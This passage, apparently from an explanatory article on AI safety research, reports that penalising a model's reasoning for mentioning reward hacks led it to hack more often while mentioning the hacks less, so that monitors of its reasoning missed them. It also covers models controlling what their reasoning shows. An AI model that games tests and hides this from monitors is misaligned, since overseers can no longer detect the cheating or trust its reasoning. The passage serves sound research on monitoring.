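Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was more than half solved. Suppose the model committed 100 hacks at the start, and the features in its answers are a fair guide to how many it committed later. It would then have committed 126 hacks in the same number of tasks at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Words about hacking fell much more steeply, perhaps because the model still mentioned many hacks but in fewer words.

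In a similar run where training could not take the reasoning into account, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the silence. It is less clear that the pressure caused the extra hacking, since reinforcement learning can increase hacking on its own. The comparison also rests on a couple of small runs, and the effect could be weaker or stronger in a large model.

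A model that loses reward when its reasoning mentions a hack can avoid the loss by not hacking or by hacking without mentioning it. The second is often easier and still earns the reward for passing the tests. The written reasoning is then a proxy for honest work, and training improves the proxy without necessarily making the work more honest. The same thing could happen to any readable part of a network, including the concepts in Steerling and the probes that Goodfire uses, if developers reward the network when that part looks innocent. Rewarding the appearance of transparency can therefore make a system more obscure than it would have been without that reward.

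A developer can avoid this by leaving the reasoning out of the reward. The developer must then tolerate some alarming text to keep the reasoning informative, and can penalise only the hacks that tests of the answers catch. Even without a penalty, the reasoning is an incomplete record. At the start of Google's run, the model did not mention about one hack in nine. Cheng adds that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores higher than any current model on a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning, and that its developers could not have known this at the time because the benchmark did not yet exist.
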